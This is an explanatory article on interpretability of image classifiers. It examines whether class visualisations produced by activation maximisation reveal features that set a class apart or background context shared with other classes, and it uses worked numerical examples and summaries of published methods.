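# Do class visualisations show what sets a class apart or background shared with other classes?

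## What is a class visualisation, and what makes a feature discriminative?

A class visualisation is a synthetic image that makes an image classifier's score for one class, such as "banana" or "dumbbell", as high as possible. Researchers compute these images to check what a classifier has learned about the class, reasoning that whatever appears in the image raises the score. In *Inceptionism*, an early example from Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) computed images for "dumbbell" from a network built at Google, and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The researchers guessed that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They did not report checking the training photographs or testing the network on a dumbbell lying alone on a floor.

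There are at least two ways to interpret the arm. It may help separate dumbbells from the other classes, because few other objects in the training photographs appear with a flexed forearm. Or it may raise the scores of barbells, rackets and hammers nearly as much, in which case it supports "dumbbell" without setting it apart. The image looks the same either way. Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues (2020) call such images class impressions. In *Saliency-driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, they explain that the usual methods produce foreground and background together, which makes it hard to judge which features matter for the class.

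### Classifiers, features and scores

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 classes. Training runs a photograph through the network, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the network's weights so that the labelled class scores a little higher next time. The label names the object but does not mark where it is, so any pattern that tends to accompany the label can come to raise the score, whether or not it is part of the object.

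A feature is a pattern in the image that some part of the network responds to. Networks in 2015 typically had 10 to 30 stacked layers, and Mordvintsev and colleagues describe a rough progression from edges and corners in the first layer, through parts such as a door or a leaf in the middle, to whole buildings or trees near the end. Naming a feature is harder than these examples suggest. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) synthesised an image for one unit (a single element of a layer) and got something like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they generated several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes, and the common element was mostly the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

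The last layer gives each class c a raw score, called its logit and written S_c. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities come to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Olah and colleagues suggest thinking of a logit as the evidence for a class, and of the probability as how likely the class is given all the evidence.

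### How activation maximisation works

The standard way to make a class visualisation is activation maximisation, which changes an input step by step so that a chosen unit responds more strongly. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) and applied it to units inside small networks. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied it to the class scores of an ImageNet classifier.

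The procedure swaps the roles of training. In training the photographs stay fixed and the weights change, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. It begins with a starting image, usually random noise. A calculation called backpropagation then finds the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels: for every pixel and colour channel, how fast the score would rise if that one value went up slightly. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the gradient has about 150,000 entries. The program moves each pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the score, runs the new image through the network, computes a new gradient, and repeats. With x(t) for the image after t steps and ε for the step size, the update is

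x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂S_c/∂x(t)

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the method, gives two stopping rules, which are to stop when the activation reaches a target or after a fixed number of steps. The same update is still in use. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) states it almost unchanged and credits Erhan and colleagues.

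Since the score is a complicated function of the pixels, the climb may end on a local peak rather than the highest one. To test how much this mattered, Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images for each unit and found, to their surprise, that most led to roughly the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same tendency and treat it as a drawback, because a unit may respond to several quite different kinds of picture and repeated runs may show only one of them. So a feature's absence from a class visualisation is weak evidence that the classifier ignores it.

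Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

The first term is the logit of the chosen class. The second penalises the sum of the squared pixel values, with a weight set by the constant λ. The network was trained on images centred on zero, so an all-zero input corresponds to the average training photograph. The optimisation starts from that input, and the average photograph is added back at the end. The gradient is ∂S_c/∂I − 2λI, so every step also pulls each pixel back towards the average, more strongly the further it is from it. A pixel keeps an extreme value only if that value raises the class score enough to offset the penalty. The logit was chosen over the softmax probability because an optimiser can raise the probability by lowering the scores of other classes.

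Activation maximisation needs some penalty or constraint of this kind, called a regulariser, because without one it tends to produce fine-grained noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a network classifies as "bell pepper" but in which no person would recognise anything. The noise seems to come partly from the network itself. According to Olah and colleagues, the operations that shrink the image from one layer to the next leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

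The penalty on image size limits extreme pixel values but does not itself make neighbouring pixels similar. Other regularisers do this more directly. The total-variation penalty adds up the absolute differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right, and subtracts a multiple of the total from the score. Addepalli and colleagues applied it to the class "tench", a freshwater fish, and obtained a texture closer to that of real photographs and a more prominent eye. Some researchers instead blur the image slightly at every step. Others randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each update, so that a pattern that depends on exact pixel alignment no longer raises the score. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps per image with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees.

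These constraints make the images easier to read, but they do not affect whether the contents are specific to the class. A patch of calm water satisfies a smoothness penalty at least as well as a scaly fish does. Images from recent work still contain such scenery. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies activation maximisation to directions inside a network that represent concepts such as "boat", rather than to class scores. One common method of finding those directions produced images with more water around the boats, more road around the cars and more grass or hay around the horses than a method based on segmentation, which marks out the objects in an image.

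### Saliency maps explain a single image

Class visualisations are easy to confuse with saliency maps, which use the same gradient. A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of a given image that affect a chosen class score. Simonyan and colleagues introduced their version alongside their class visualisations. They compute the gradient of S_c once for an existing photograph, leave the photograph unchanged, and display each pixel's largest gradient magnitude across the three colour channels.

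A saliency map for a picture of a tench can highlight only what is in that picture. If the picture has no water in it, the map cannot show whether water would have raised the score for tench. The contents of a class visualisation come from the classifier and the choice of starting image and regulariser, not from a photograph. Simonyan and colleagues describe it as depicting the notion of a class that the network has memorised. Olah and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the synthesis of examples "feature visualisation" and the explanation of a given example "attribution".

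### Location, specificity and reliance

Discussions of class visualisations often run together three questions about a feature such as the arm on the dumbbell:

- Location: is the feature on the labelled object or in the background?
- Specificity: does it raise the score of this class relative to its rivals, or does it raise the scores of several classes by similar amounts?
- Reliance: does the classifier's output on real photographs change when someone removes, adds or replaces the feature?

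A discriminative feature is one that raises a class's score relative to the scores of named rival classes. A shared feature raises several scores by similar amounts. Neither definition mentions location, and all four combinations of location and specificity occur:

| | Specific to the class | Shared with other classes |
|---|---|---|
| **On the object** | A zebra's stripes | Fur, for one breed of dog |
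| **In the background** | A court, for "basketball" (fairly specific) | Water, for one species of fish |

Fur and the basketball court are the two cells where being part of the object doesn't match being discriminative. Fur is part of the dog, but ImageNet contains well over a hundred breeds and most of them have it, so removing everything outside the dog would still leave a good deal of evidence shared with other classes. The court is not part of the ball, but few other classes appear with one. It is only fairly specific to basketball, since "volleyball" is also an ImageNet class and its photographs can show an indoor court too. Addepalli and colleagues write that background features are clearly not discriminative because many other classes may have them as well, which seems right for water but too strong for the court.

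Whether something counts as background also depends on the label. A web is background in a photograph labelled "garden spider", but ImageNet has a separate class for "spider web". Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, split a classifier's output for one such photograph into a grid of local predictions. The classifier predicted "spider web" for the patches of web and "garden spider" for the patches on the animal. The background here supports a competing class, unlike water, which supports many fish classes at once.

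Showing that a network relies on a feature requires separate evidence, because a network can encode information that doesn't affect its answers. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, trained a small network to decide whether a bar in a noisy image was vertical or horizontal. Each bar was red or green, independently of its orientation. The network reached 100% accuracy on the test images and did not rely on colour. Yet a simple linear classifier could read the colour from the network's internal activations, and an established test of which concepts matter to a network flagged colour as significant in two of its three layers, which could have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that the network used colour to judge orientation.

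A class visualisation is more closely tied to the output than those internal activations are, because every update follows the class score. But it is still an artificial image, and a feature that raises the score there may have little effect in a photograph. Editing photographs can test this. Nguyen and colleagues used a captioning network, which writes a sentence about an image. The images they synthesised to produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" showed branches with no birds. They then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned one. The synthetic images had suggested that the branch was enough, and the edited photograph confirmed it for that picture. Karjauv found similar evidence for the basketball court. After he covered the labelled object, several classifiers still predicted "basketball" somewhere in the surrounding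 scene.

The arm in the dumbbell visualisations is part of the background context, meaning everything outside the labelled object. If arms also predict the label in the training photographs, as Mordvintsev and colleagues supposed, they are a spurious feature. The visualisations do not show whether arms are specific to dumbbells or how much the network relies on them to classify photographs.

### Discriminative relative to which classes?

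Whether a feature is discriminative depends on which classes are being compared, which the table above leaves out. The stripes it lists as specific to zebras distinguish them from horses, but help much less in distinguishing them from tigers, where the main difference is the zebra's horse-like body. Schrouff and colleagues found that both "striped" and "horse" had a positive influence on a classifier's score for "zebra", which makes sense if the classifier has to separate zebras from many kinds of animal at once.

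Softmax makes this precise. Dividing the probability of class c by that of a rival r cancels the denominator and leaves

P_c / P_r = exp(S_c − S_r)

The odds of one class against another therefore depend only on the difference between their logits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding water to an image raises the logit of "tench" by 2.0 and that of "goldfish" by 1.9, and lowers that of "zebra" by 0.5. The odds of tench against goldfish rise by a factor of only about 1.1, while the odds of tench against zebra rise by a factor of about 12. Water is then a feature that tench shares with goldfish but that discriminates it from zebra, so whether a feature is discriminative for a class depends on which other class it is compared with.

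Philosophers and psychologists reached a similar position about explanation in general. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a why-question compares a fact with a foil, the alternative that did not happen, and people choose explanations based on the difference between the two. The review credits Hesslow with the first clear definition, in which an explanation cites a property that the object has and that the objects in a chosen comparison set lack. For a classifier, a contrastive explanation is an account of why it favours one class over a stated alternative.

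Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) apply the idea to features in *CASE*. They begin with the features that have a positive gradient for a class, meaning that a small increase in the feature raises the class score. They note that such features support the class but may not be specific to it. They then define a class's uniquely discriminative features as those that remain after removing every feature that also supports a class in a chosen contrast set. In their example of the tiger shark against the great white shark, this removes the marine features common to both and leaves the subtler differences.

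Taken literally, that definition is stricter than a comparison of logits. It would exclude a feature that added 5 to the score of "tiger shark" and 0.1 to that of "great white shark", because the feature supports both classes, even though it separates them very well. For most purposes the size of the difference seems the more useful measure, and it matches the odds above.

In the original report on activation maximisation, Erhan and colleagues asked how specific the resulting patterns are to the units they target. They fed each unit's optimal pattern back into the network, recorded how strongly every other unit responded, and found that the patterns were mostly specific to their own units. Images that maximise a class score can be less specific. Nguyen and colleagues note that maximising the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to give an image that also strongly activates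 "impala", because the two animals look alike. The objective that Simonyan and colleagues maximised contains no term for any of the other classes, of which there are 999 in a 1,000-class problem.

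## Why does maximising a class score draw shared context?

With the other classes left out of the objective, a feature counts for just as much whether it raises one logit or several hundred.

### A high logit does not show that a class is favoured

In the earlier example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 gave probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Adding 10 to each logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax formula by exp(10), which cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The probabilities therefore stay the same, and the first class still has a probability of 0.867 even though its logit has risen from 5 to 15.

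The added amount can also vary from one image to the next. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, take an arbitrary function g of the image x and add it to the logit of every class k:

S̃_k(x) = S_k(x) + g(x)

The altered classifier gives the same probabilities as the original for every image, but the gradient of each logit has changed by ∇g(x), which could be anything. They conclude that single logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. Suppose g(x) were 100 times the average blueness of the image. No classification would change, yet activation maximisation would produce a very blue picture for "hen", "pineapple" and "tiger shark".

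*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes such a change to VGG19, a widely used image classifier, by adding the same amount, computed from one of its later layers, to every logit. The output probabilities stay the same, and so do heatmaps computed from them, but heatmaps computed from the logits can change. In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang give a simpler version for a linear classifier. If one feature's weight goes up by the same amount for every class, the predictions don't change, but the feature seems to contribute more to each class.

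These cases are constructed, so they don't show whether ordinary training produces a common shift. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that nothing in training pushes a network to tie image features to a shift of all the logits. The paper nevertheless reports that an image's brightness shifts the logits of a robust classifier, one trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input.

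### Logit or probability?

One possible remedy is to maximise the class probability, which also depends on the scores of other classes. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit because a probability can rise merely through a fall in those other scores. They also tried maximising the probability, found the results "not visually prominent", and took this as confirmation. A later survey by Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, recommends the logit for the same reason.

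In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues also report that maximising logits gave better-looking images than maximising probabilities, but they were less sure why. The standard explanation, they say, is that a class's probability can be raised by lowering the scores of other classes. They suggest that the softmax function may instead just be harder to optimise through. They tried an equivalent objective, based on the logarithm of the summed exponentials, that had helped in work on adversarial examples, but it seemed no better than the raw probability.

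The gradient of the probability gives some support to the alternative:

∇P_c = P_c · (∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k)

The factor P_c at the front makes the gradient tiny when the class is improbable. If random noise gets a probability of 0.001 for the chosen class, the first step is a thousand times smaller than the bracket alone would give. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this kind of numerical trouble, rather than the presence of the other classes, may have caused the poor images. Taking the logarithm removes the factor:

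∇log P_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k

They report that this version works well in practice. The work they draw on also used a learned model of realistic images, and Olah and colleagues say that very strong regularisation of that kind fixes the problem, so the two reports may not conflict. These comparisons concern how clear the images look, so they don't establish which objective leaves less background.

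The sum in the last formula includes class c itself. Moving that term out gives a form that is easier to interpret:

∇log P_c = (1 − P_c) · (∇S_c − Σ_{k≠c} α_k ∇S_k), where α_k = P_k / (1 − P_c)

The α_k are the rivals' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. The second bracket therefore contrasts the class with its rivals, weighting each rival by its probability for the current image. Wang and Wang propose the same contrast for explaining photographs. If an image already looks like a fish, "goldfish" and similar classes have most of the weight, and the water largely cancels out of the gradient for "tench". If the image is still noise, the weight is usually spread over many unrelated classes, few of which involve water, so the water remains in the gradient.

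The first bracket, 1 − P_c, shrinks the contrast as the classifier becomes confident, leaving only a hundredth of it at a probability of 0.99. By then, almost nothing pushes out shared features that entered the image early, when the rivals were a mixture of all the other classes. So maximising the probability does compare the class with the right rivals, but the comparison may come late and weaken quickly.

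Rearranging the same formula shows what the logit adds:

∇S_c = ∇log P_c + Σ_k P_k ∇S_k

The first term on the right favours features that set the class apart from its likely rivals. The second is the average gradient of all the class logits, weighted by the classes' current probabilities, and it favours features that raise the logits of the likely classes together. Maximising the logit adds both kinds of feature. If the image already resembles a fish, the second term can easily favour mostly water.

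The difference appears in real networks. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments on nine ImageNet classifiers. They changed the pixels of validation photographs along various gradients, by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Following the logit's gradient raised the logit of the target class. Following the gradient of the weighted contrast, or of the difference from the strongest rival, raised that class's probability and the network's accuracy. These were very small changes to existing photographs. A class visualisation starts from almost nothing and takes many steps, but each step uses the same gradients.

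A photograph of a black-footed albatross in Wang and Wang's paper illustrates the problem with the logit. The classifier gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" 0.221. Heatmaps computed from the two logits both highlighted the bird. Wang and Wang then blurred the pixels that the albatross heatmap marked as counting against the albatross. This should have raised the albatross's probability or at least left it unchanged, but the probability fell below 0.05. Most of the bird's features supported both species, but they supported the fulmar more.

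### Context common to every class tends to cancel

The arbitrary function g could in principle put anything into every class visualisation. Ordinary training limits this, at least for the usual kind of last layer. That layer is linear: the network turns an image into a list of feature values h, and each class k has a list of weights w_k, so that

S_k = w_k · h

Each class's logit also includes a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient with respect to the image. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log P_t, where t is the labelled class. The gradient of this loss with respect to a logit is P_k − 1 for the labelled class and P_k for every other class. As *The Z-loss* (2016) notes, these gradients sum to zero because the probabilities sum to one. With the three probabilities above and the first class as the correct one, the gradients are −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016.

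The gradient for each class's weights is that same number multiplied by h, so the gradients for all the weight lists also sum to zero. Whatever a training photograph adds to the labelled class's weights, it subtracts in total from the other classes' weights. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) gives this derivation for language models, whose last layer has the same form with words in place of image classes. It shows that under stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, the average of the weight lists stays at its starting value. The same holds with momentum, which carries over part of each earlier update.

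The starting average is usually small because the initial weights are random, and the average of 1,000 random lists is about 3% as long as a typical one. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reduces it further. If each step removes one part in ten thousand, about 0.005% of the initial average is left after 100,000 steps. Weight decay also directly favours weights that average to zero. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, write the total squared size of the weights as the size after subtracting the average list, plus a term that grows with the average. Subtracting the average leaves every probability unchanged, so among versions of a last layer that give identical probabilities, the one whose weights average to zero has the smallest weights.

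The average logit equals the average weight list multiplied by h. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) use this identity in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* to keep logits from growing too large. If the average list is zero, the logits of any image also average to zero (again leaving aside the constants). No feature can then raise all the logits at once, and a high logit for one class has to come with lower logits elsewhere. In that case, a class's logit already contrasts it with the average of all classes, though not with similar classes in particular.

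**Subtracting the average logit tends to remove context common to all classes but keep most of the context shared by a small group of them.** Suppose a feature adds 1 to the logit of every class in a 1,000-class problem. Subtracting the average leaves nothing. If the feature adds 1 to only 100 classes, as water might, the average is 0.1, and subtracting it leaves 0.9 for those 100 classes and −0.1 for the other 900. In general, a feature shared equally by a fraction f of the classes keeps 1 − f of its effect on those classes. Whether a feature drops out therefore depends on the list of classes. Feathers should largely drop out of a classifier that only distinguishes species of bird, but they should stay in an ImageNet classifier, where most classes have none.

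A bird classifier provides some indirect evidence for this. Eriksson and colleagues fine-tuned a network on 200 species, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and compared ordinary heatmaps with heatmaps that had the average of the other species subtracted. The two looked extremely similar. The derivation predicts this, because if the gradients of all 200 logits sum to zero, subtracting the average of the other 199 only makes the heatmap about half a percent stronger. The result doesn't confirm the derivation, since unrelated gradients would also mostly cancel in an average, but a large component common to all the species would probably have made the two kinds of heatmap visibly different.

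The cancellation is inexact for networks trained with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which scale each weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients. Updates scaled by different amounts no longer sum to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained language models of 125 to 760 million parameters with standard Adam, and the average weight list was 63% to 82% as long as a typical list. When they made Adam use the same scaling for every word, this fell to 1% to 3%. They attribute the drift from zero to differences in word frequency, which can span several orders of magnitude. ImageNet's classes are much more even in size, so I expect less drift there, but their experiments did not include image classifiers.

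### Two sharks, a hen and a pineapple

A small invented classifier shows the effect in numbers. It has two features, water and stripes, and four classes with these weights:

| Class | Water | Stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger shark | 2 | 1.5 |
| Great white shark | 2 | −0.5 |
| Hen | −2 | −0.5 |
| Pineapple | −2 | −0.5 |

Each column sums to zero, as the derivation requires. The feature values form a vector of length 1. This constraint stands in for a regulariser, so more water leaves less room for stripes.

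The logit of "tiger shark" is 2 × water + 1.5 × stripes. It reaches its maximum of 2.5 at (0.8, 0.6), where the features point in the same direction as the weights. Water makes up 64% of the squared length of that vector. The great white's logit is 1.3 and the other two are −1.9, so the tiger shark's probability is about 0.75. Someone looking at the resulting image would see a lot of water and might think it is the main thing that identifies a tiger shark.

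Now maximise the tiger shark's logit minus the great white's. The water weights cancel and leave 2 × stripes, so the best vector is (0, 1), with stripes and no water. Maximising the probability gives something in between:

| What is maximised | Water, stripes | Water's share of squared length | Probability of tiger shark | Odds against great white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger shark logit | 0.80, 0.60 | 64% | 0.75 | 3.3 to 1 |
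| Tiger shark probability | 0.45, 0.89 | 20% | 0.82 | 6.0 to 1 |
| Tiger shark minus great white | 0, 1 | 0% | 0.71 | 7.4 to 1 |

Water separates sharks from hens and pineapples but not one shark from the other. The image with stripes alone has the best odds against the great white but the lowest overall probability of the three, because the hen and the pineapple become more plausible without water. Leaving the water out is therefore right for showing what separates the two sharks, but wrong for showing what separates a shark from all the other classes. Anyone using a method that subtracts the evidence for rival classes has to choose between such comparisons.

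The example also shows the contrast fading. At (0.8, 0.6) the gradient of the log-probability is about 0.07 for water and 0.49 for stripes, so the next step would add mostly stripes. If the vector could grow to length 5 in the same direction, reaching (4, 3), the probability would be 0.998 and the gradient about a hundred times smaller, but the water would still be there. Even the direct comparison with the great white has a gradient of zero for water, so the gradient itself neither adds water nor removes it. Water disappears in the table only because the limit on length forces a trade-off between water and stripes.

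### Context in the training photographs

The example assumed its weights, but a real network learns a positive weight for water in its shark classes because water appears in photographs of sharks. Training on a photograph labelled "tiger shark" moves that class's weights towards all the features present, in proportion to 1 − P_t. It also moves each rival class's weights away from those features, in proportion to the rival's probability. Early in training, the probability is spread over many classes, most of them unrelated to the sea, and water easily distinguishes sharks from nearly all of them. Training on a photograph of a great white lowers the tiger shark's weight for water, but only to the extent that the network confuses the two sharks.

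Information about the surroundings reaches the logits. Teterwak and colleagues trained a generator, a network that produces images, to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the logits alone. The reconstructions generally kept the colours, textures and backgrounds, but lost finer background details and the exact positions of things. The generator had learned from ImageNet, so it may have filled in some typical scenery.

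The clearest demonstration that context can appear without being optimised for comes from object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. In *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, Cao and Johnson (2021) used detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with a box drawn around each labelled object. Such a detector scores a large number of preset boxes, called anchors. Cao and Johnson picked one anchor and changed the image to raise that anchor's probability for a chosen class. They did not constrain the other anchors, so the detector could report other objects elsewhere or none at all.

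Other objects also appeared in the images, including broccoli near the carrot, a bed and a couch below the dog and the cat, and a potted plant near the couch. To measure how often this happened, Cao and Johnson generated 1,000 images per category from different random starts, fed them back into the detector, and counted the other objects it detected with a confidence above 0.5. People appeared near more than 20% of beds, but beds rarely appeared near people. Objects also tended to appear in consistent positions, with surfboards and boats below a person and birds and umbrellas above.

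Learned co-occurrence seems to explain the extra objects better than visual similarity does. Similarity, which makes an image for "hartebeest" also activate "impala", could explain the broccoli. But people don't look like beds, and similarity alone would not put surfboards below a person and umbrellas above. The extra objects appeared even though the detectors had been trained with boxes showing where each object was, which should make them less dependent on context than a classifier trained on labels alone. The objective was also a probability rather than a raw score.

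The amount of context varied with the size of the anchor. Small dogs appeared with people, and small cars with roads or houses. Very large objects had little coherent context and often broke up into disconnected parts and textures. Cao and Johnson note that ImageNet photographs mostly show large objects, so the results for small anchors may overstate how much scenery to expect from an ImageNet classifier. They hypothesise that the detectors use the extra objects for recognition. This is plausible, since little else in the optimisation would have produced them, but they did not remove the objects from the synthetic images to see how far the target's score would fall.

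Srinivas and Fleuret give a more general explanation by treating the exponential of a logit as proportional to the joint probability of an image and its label. The softmax formula then follows from the ordinary rules of probability. On this view, maximising the logit of "tiger shark" searches for the most typical photograph of a tiger shark, and a typical one has water in it whether or not the water helps to tell sharks apart. To test the idea, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with an extra training term that brought this implied distribution closer to the real one. The gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Moving the distribution away from the real one made the gradients less structured and less useful. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that ordinary training produces some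 of the same alignment by accident, and they doubt that activation maximisation reveals much about how a classifier tells classes apart.

### Context from the image prior

Some of the scenery may come from the regulariser rather than the classifier. Every regulariser builds in an assumption about what images look like, known as an image prior. A smoothness penalty is a weak prior, but more recent methods use a stronger one, a generator trained on real photographs. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, the generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image, and the optimiser changes those numbers instead of the pixels. This avoids much of the noise and makes the image less likely to fill up with repeated copies of the object. It also limits the search to images the generator can produce. If the generator was trained mostly on photographs of fish in water, it may be hard to get an image of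 a fish without water.

Nguyen and colleagues write the combined procedure, leaving out a small amount of random noise, as

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ · ∇log P_c + ε₂ · ∇log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of the image under the prior. The first term pulls towards the class and the second towards realistic images in general. As P_c approaches 1 the first term fades, for the reason given above, and the prior increasingly decides what fills the rest of the picture. With a perfect prior and the right amount of noise, the procedure would generate realistic photographs of the class, complete with their usual backgrounds, even if the classifier ignored those backgrounds entirely.

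Olah and colleagues also note that learned priors give the most photorealistic images but can make it unclear what came from the model and what came from the prior. Nguyen and colleagues tested their generator by training a classifier on ImageNet photographs with the colour channels swapped. The visualisations came out in the swapped colours, although the generator had learned from normal ones, so the prior had not overridden the classifier. The test only covered colour, however, and a generator that can reproduce unusual colours might still add water around a fish because the two appeared together in its training images. A weaker prior reduces that risk but produces noisier images. Comparing visualisations made with different priors can also help, since scenery that appears with only one prior probably comes largely from that prior.

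## Can image generation be steered towards the features that matter?

Researchers have tried to make class visualisations more informative by changing how the image is generated. Addepalli and colleagues wanted to suppress the background and keep only discriminative features. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, wanted images that people can understand, and Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, wanted a written account of what a classifier responds to. Their results are easier to read than those of plain activation maximisation, but a readable image can still consist largely of features that other classes share.

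### Larger steps for salient pixels

Addepalli and colleagues started with ordinary activation maximisation of a class's logit in VGG-F, an early ImageNet classifier. For "Madagascar cat" (a lemur), the image showed two animals after 100 iterations, three after 200 and four after 500.

A logit can rise because the features already in the image become more convincing, or because the same features appear in more places. The lemur run involved some of both. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar pattern for "bell pepper", with pieces of pepper scattered around the image. They point out that adding another local feature is easier than coordinating thousands of pixels into one coherent object. They also suggest that the network may have learned only local parts, such as shiny green skin, not the whole pepper.

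Addepalli and colleagues wanted image generation to improve the existing features rather than add more. They considered penalising the number of pixels that contribute to the score, but this would need a threshold for what counts as a strong contribution, and the right threshold varies between images. They made three other changes instead.

The first was the total-variation penalty described earlier, which favours smooth images. Blurring a finished image would soften every edge, but applying the penalty during optimisation lets an edge remain if it raises the logit by more than it raises the penalty.

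They also gave each pixel its own step size, based on the gradients it had received so far. With g_i for the gradient at step i, the accumulated gradient is

G_i = i · G_(i−1) + C_i · g_i / ‖g_i‖

The weight C_i rises from 0 to 4 over the first 150 steps and then stays at 4. Dividing G_i by its length gives a map of step sizes for the next update, so pixels with consistently strong gradients change faster. The map takes almost no extra computation because gradient ascent already computes the gradients.

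The factor i in this formula gives earlier gradients a lot of weight. Applied literally for 500 steps, it would multiply the early gradients by 500 factorial, which is too large for a computer's usual number formats, so the program presumably rescales the total to length one at each step. In that case, each new gradient has about 2.7% of the weight of the accumulated map during the first 150 steps and 0.8% by step 500, so the regions with the most weight early on will tend to keep it.

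The last change was a growing circular mask. After 500 iterations, the program finds the circle where the step sizes have the largest total magnitude. It then develops the image again from the centre of that circle, changing only the pixels inside a mask whose radius grows from 1 to 150 pixels over 150 iterations. This makes a second lemur less likely, since the picture grows outwards from one place. It does less to keep out the background, because the image is only 224 pixels wide and a circle of radius 150 around its centre covers nearly all of it. Addepalli and colleagues say the total-variation penalty makes the area around the object fade.

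**None of these changes compares the class with any other class.** The step sizes come from the gradient of the same logit, so they are larger for features that raise that logit strongly, even if those features raise another class's logit just as much. In the invented shark classifier above, the gradient of the tiger shark's logit was 2 for water and 1.5 for stripes. If each feature's step size is also proportional to its gradient, the effective gradients become 4 and 2.25. Water's share of the squared length then rises from 64% to 76%, so the picture would contain more water than before. The method suppresses background only where the background has weaker gradients than the object.

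The premise that background features are "clearly not discriminative" also has a problem, even for water, which seemed to be a good example. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, generated images for four neurons in an ImageNet classifier and found that each responded strongly only to its own kind of water. They also edited photographs of a fireboat and an alligator to strengthen one internal component associated with "great white shark". The surface of the water changed and no shark appeared, but the classifier now predicted "great white shark", with the boat and the alligator still in view. Since this was its top prediction, that kind of water must have counted more towards great white shark than even towards tiger shark. These are only two pictures, but they show that a method that always fades out the surroundings could remove discriminative evidence.

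Restricting the image to one object can also hide evidence. Görgün and colleagues found that the neurons most relevant to "pineapple" in a different network responded to groups of fruit, which appear in many of the training photographs. A visualisation limited to one pineapple could not show this.

The evidence for saliency-driven class impressions is a set of example images from VGG-F, shown beside images from an earlier method. The new images look cleaner and usually contain one object. Addepalli and colleagues did not measure how much the images also raised the logits of similar classes, though this would have been simple to check. They did combine classes in one image, for instance by growing a fish in one part and a hen in another, but this merges the evidence for the two classes without comparing it.

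### Matching photographs of the class

Görgün and colleagues start with a noise image and, rather than maximising the class score, change it until its activations inside the network are distributed like those of 50 randomly chosen training photographs of the class. They argue that this discourages both repeated objects and artificial patterns that happen to produce very high activations.

The program matches activations one channel at a time. Each channel in a layer responds to one kind of pattern at every position in the image. For each channel, the program sorts the synthetic image's activations by size, does the same for each photograph, and averages the photographs' sorted lists. It then pairs the synthetic values with the averages by rank, starting with the largest of each. The loss is the mean squared difference between the paired values, summed over several layers, and the program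 uses its gradient to change the pixels.

Suppose a channel responds to dogs' ears and has activations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 at four positions in the synthetic image. If the sorted averages for the photographs are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, the strongest activation already matches its target. The next two are far above theirs, so the updates weaken the extra ears. Plain activation maximisation would have kept them because they raise the score. Sorting discards the positions of the activations, which may be one reason the method struggles with complicated layouts such as an ambulance's.

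If most photographs of a class show grass, however, the program also matches the channels for grass. Görgün and colleagues recognise this and propose weighting each activation by its relevance. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, an established technique that passes a target neuron's output back through the network, dividing it among the units that contributed. For example, the photographs that activate a neuron for an animal's ear often show animals on grass, so the grass channels are active as well. But grass contributes little to the ear neuron's output, so its relevance is low and it has little effect on the matching.

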